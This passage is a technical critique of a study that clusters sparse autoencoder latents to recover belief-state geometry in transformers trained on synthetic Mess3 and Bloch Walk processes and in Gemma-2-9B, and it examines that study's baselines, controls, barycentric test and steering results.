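The baseline predicts the belief from the latest output alone. For the first Mess3 factor, the average belief when the latest output is A is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), which lies at a squared distance of 0.400 from the centre of the triangle. The corners are the furthest points from the centre, at a squared distance of 0.667, so the latest output explains at least 0.400/0.667, or 60%, of the variance in the belief. In a Bloch Walk, the average point given the latest output lies 2αβ/(α² + β²) from the centre of a disc of radius 1, so the latest output explains at least the square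 of that distance as a fraction of the variance.

Only the first group clearly beats this baseline. A similar calculation shows that the latest output can explain at most about 87% of the variance for this factor, so the first group, which scores 0.893, must also reflect earlier tokens. The other four groups may contain nothing about the beliefs beyond a partial record of the latest output. The 0.314 score and both Bloch Walk scores still fall below the baseline if the names follow a different order.

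The baseline has one unfair advantage because it uses information about how each token splits into five outputs, which the transformer and the clustering were not given. A one-to-one match between groups and components is therefore some evidence that the method can find the parts of a process, but much weaker evidence that it finds belief states.

Levinson describes the recovery as unsupervised, and the groups were formed without the true beliefs. But he used the true beliefs to match each group to a component and to choose the best of many settings. The layers and values of k alone give 39 combinations, and six is an obvious number of groups only to someone who expects five components and some noise. He also mentions that the SAE with k = 3 recovered the Mess3 component best, so no single setting was best for everything. Someone studying a new network without access to the true beliefs wouldn't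 know which setting to trust.

Levinson also reports no control using random groups of latents for the known process, although the language model experiments included one. With 256 latents in six groups, the average group has about 43. If the regression could use all the latents in a group, even a random group might predict a two-dimensional belief fairly well.

Direct regression from the residual stream does far better, but it uses the correct belief at every training token. Shai and colleagues (2024) used it to recover the beliefs for a single Mess3 process, and Shai and colleagues (2026) did the same for all five parts of a similar product process. More recently, in *The geometry of nonergodic composition* (2026), Ray, Riechers and Shai trained a four-layer transformer on strings that each came from one of two Mess3 processes. Linear regression recovered the beliefs from its activations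 with an R² of about 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network. An R² near 0.5 can therefore come from a network that has learned nothing, although the figure will differ for other processes.

Levinson doesn't report such a regression for his own transformer, so we can't tell how much of the shortfall in the table comes from the SAE, the clustering or the transformer.

### Separate regions and mixed components

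Levinson plotted where the latents in the best group were active within each component's triangle or disc. Two latents divided the space. One fired near the top corner of the Mess3 triangles and at the centre of the Bloch Walk discs, and the other fired near the two bottom corners of the triangles and around the rims of the discs. This is the tiling we expect from the sparsity argument. In principle, k = 12 is enough for an exact reconstruction, but it leaves little room for anything else in the residual stream.

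The same plots show that the latents depended on more than one component. The five components are independent, so a latent that depended only on the first Mess3 factor would fire equally often near each corner of the other two triangles. Instead, the first latent fired most often near the top corner of all three. The plots can't show whether it responds to each factor separately or fires only when several are near the top at once. Either way, clamping it would be a poor test of any single belief.

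Levinson also found mixing in the transformer itself. He used PCA to find projections that showed each component clearly, but every projection also separated the outputs of at least one other component. For example, the third and fourth principal components separated the outputs of the two Bloch Walks and one Mess3 factor. He concluded that the residual stream encodes several components along the same directions.

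This seems to conflict with Shai and colleagues (2026), whose transformers represented the components in nearly perpendicular planes, but PCA may explain the difference. PCA orders directions by variance, regardless of component, so if two components vary by similar amounts, a principal direction can combine them even when their planes are exactly perpendicular. Shai and colleagues avoided this by varying one component at a time, so their result is better evidence about how the transformer arranges the beliefs. Doing the same with Levinson's transformer would show whether its components overlapped or whether the SAE and PCA mixed them.

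Clustering the latents by direction may have made the results worse. Bhalla and colleagues tested five measures of similarity on SAE latents from the language model Llama 3.1 8B, using the three best latents for each of three variables (colours, days of the week and temperature). Two measures based on which latents fire together grouped them correctly, but the similarity of decoder directions did not. The test covers only nine latents and compares them in pairs, whereas k-subspace clustering can put perpendicular directions in one group. Even so, a latent that combines two components lies in neither component's subspace, so k-subspace clustering cannot place it correctly.

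One of the successful measures could also help to tell tiling from corner latents. It is an Ising model, which assigns the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

to each pattern of active latents. Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i is active and −1 if it isn't, hᵢ accounts for how often it fires, and Jᵢⱼ measures how far two latents attract or exclude each other. Corner latents for the same belief fire together, so their J should be positive. Tiles for different regions rarely do, so theirs should be negative. On a known process, one could compare these signs with the latents' actual regions.

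### The search in Gemma

Levinson then applied the method to Google's language model Gemma-2-9B. He divided the decoder directions of an existing layer-20 SAE with 16,384 latents into 512 groups and, separately, into 768. He fitted AANets to the groups' activity on web text and selected 13 candidate groups, eleven with three corners and two with four. As controls, he divided the latents at random into groups of the same sizes. Only three of these random groups passed the geometric screening.

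He had no true beliefs to compare against, so he needed other evidence that a triangle represents a mixture of states. He worried about what he calls a tiling artifact (a narrower use of "tiling" than usual), in which a group of latents seems to form a triangle although the best single latent already contains all the information that predicts the next token. His main safeguard is the barycentric test, which checks whether the coordinates inside the triangle predict the model's output better than any single latent does.

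For each cluster, he chose the 50 tokens whose probabilities varied most. For each token, he fitted one linear model that predicts its log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and one from each latent in the cluster. He compared the coordinates' R² with that of the best latent for that token, and used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the coordinates did better across the 50 tokens. He ran the test separately on text positions near a corner of the triangle and on those in its interior.

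Five of the 13 candidate clusters passed at least one version of the test. Three passed near the corners, four passed in the interior, and two passed both. No null cluster passed either. The table shows how often the coordinates beat the best latent, along with scores from a steering test described below. Each cluster's name starts with the number of groups in the division it came from.

| Cluster | Latents | Wins near corners | Wins in the interior | Steering score |
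|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | 100% | 58% | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | 0% | 100% | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | 0% | 84% | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | 98% | 16% | 0.419 |
| Highest null result | 17–51 | 22% | 0% | 0.358 |

Levinson's central result is that five of the 13 real clusters passed and none of the three null clusters did. Three null clusters are too few to show that real clusters pass more often. If both kinds were equally likely to pass, all five passes would be real clusters 29% of the time.

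The sizes of the differences are more informative than the very small p-values. For 512_181, the mean R² near the corners was 0.612 for the coordinates and 0.539 for the best latent. In the interior, it was 0.235 for the coordinates and 0.160 for the best latent. When the coordinates do better on all 50 tokens, the test gives a p-value of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, however small the differences are. The test also treats the 50 tokens as independent, although all their predictions come from the same text positions.

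Another, simpler explanation for a pass is that triangle coordinates contain two numbers, while a single latent provides only one. Any group whose latents carry two useful pieces of information could therefore pass, whether or not they represent a belief state. Levinson considers this possible for 512_181, whose 26 latents may combine several overlapping distinctions. Comparing the coordinates with the best pair of latents would be fairer.

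The test can also reject a real belief. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A depends only on the belief in state A, and likewise for B and C. If a dictionary had a perfect latent for each corner, each latent would predict its own token as well as the full coordinates do. Since the test picks the best latent separately for each token, the coordinates would never do better. A dictionary that tiled the triangle would probably pass, because no single tile covers the whole range of any probability. So the test doesn't rule out tiling in the general sense, and it favours dictionaries that split a belief over those that isolate its corners.

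### Steering towards a corner

In the second test, Levinson intervened on Gemma's activations by shifting them toward a chosen corner, then had the model continue the text. He used a second language model to judge whether the continuation fitted a description of that corner. He tried three strengths and three durations, from a single position to the whole continuation, and reported the best combination for each cluster.

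Eight of the 13 clusters qualified by having at least two recognisable corners. Their scores ranged from 0.118 to 0.419, while the null clusters' scores ranged from 0.150 to 0.358. Only one real cluster, 768_596, scored above the best null cluster.

This cluster was also one of the five that passed the barycentric test, and Levinson considers the agreement between the two tests his strongest evidence. But the other four were never steered, because their corners had no recognisable descriptions. The agreement therefore rests on a single cluster and doesn't show that the barycentric test generally picks out clusters that can be steered.

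The details of 768_596 don't look much like a belief either. Its corners seem to correspond to text in the third, first and second person. Near each corner, one latent supplies at least 97% of the group's activity. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, the coordinates predicted nothing (mean R² of −0.003), while the best latent reached 0.093. The third corner was hard to recognise even in unaltered text, and about 78% of the examples near a corner were near that one. A few latents for separate kinds of text would explain this pattern at least as well as a probability distribution over grammatical persons would. Levinson presents the Gemma results as preliminary and notes that they don't confirm that the model tracks a belief.

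### What the known process could and could not validate

The product process showed that grouping decoder directions can partly separate components that no token reveals. In some cases, the elbow also gave the right number of corners for a Mess3 belief. Levinson reports the barycentric test only for Gemma, so the product process did not validate it. Running the test on the small transformer would be easy and would show how often groups with a known belief pass. The Bloch Walk groups would be especially useful because they are two-dimensional but have no corners. If they passed too, the test would be detecting two-dimensional variables in general, not beliefs over a few hidden states.

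Tests on a known process also can't show that the variables of ordinary text take the same form. In the product process, all five beliefs are active at every token, so they are not sparse at all. Ray and colleagues expect text to be sparser, because a document usually comes from one kind of source and most other sources soon stop being relevant.

Their two Mess3 processes are a small model of this. The beliefs over the six hidden states form two triangles, each scaled by the probability that its process produced the string. As evidence accumulates, one triangle grows to full size and the other shrinks towards zero. So few components are active late in the string, but an active one still uses several dimensions. Ray and colleagues argue that interpretability methods should look for "sparse dense subspaces" of this kind rather than sparse single directions. They trained no SAE, so it is unknown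 whether an ordinary one would do better here than on the product process. Training one would separate two possible causes of Levinson's low scores, the number of beliefs active at once and the number of dimensions in each.

Other recent work does not fill this gap. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* scored its SAE only on discrete states, not on beliefs. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, the ideal observer identifies the current state 76% of the time and a linear probe on the trained transformer 58% of the time, so the transformer holds some information about the state. However, the study trained no SAE on that transformer. Training one and then applying Levinson's clustering and barycentric test would show whether these methods can find a belief over eight states among all the other properties of the text.
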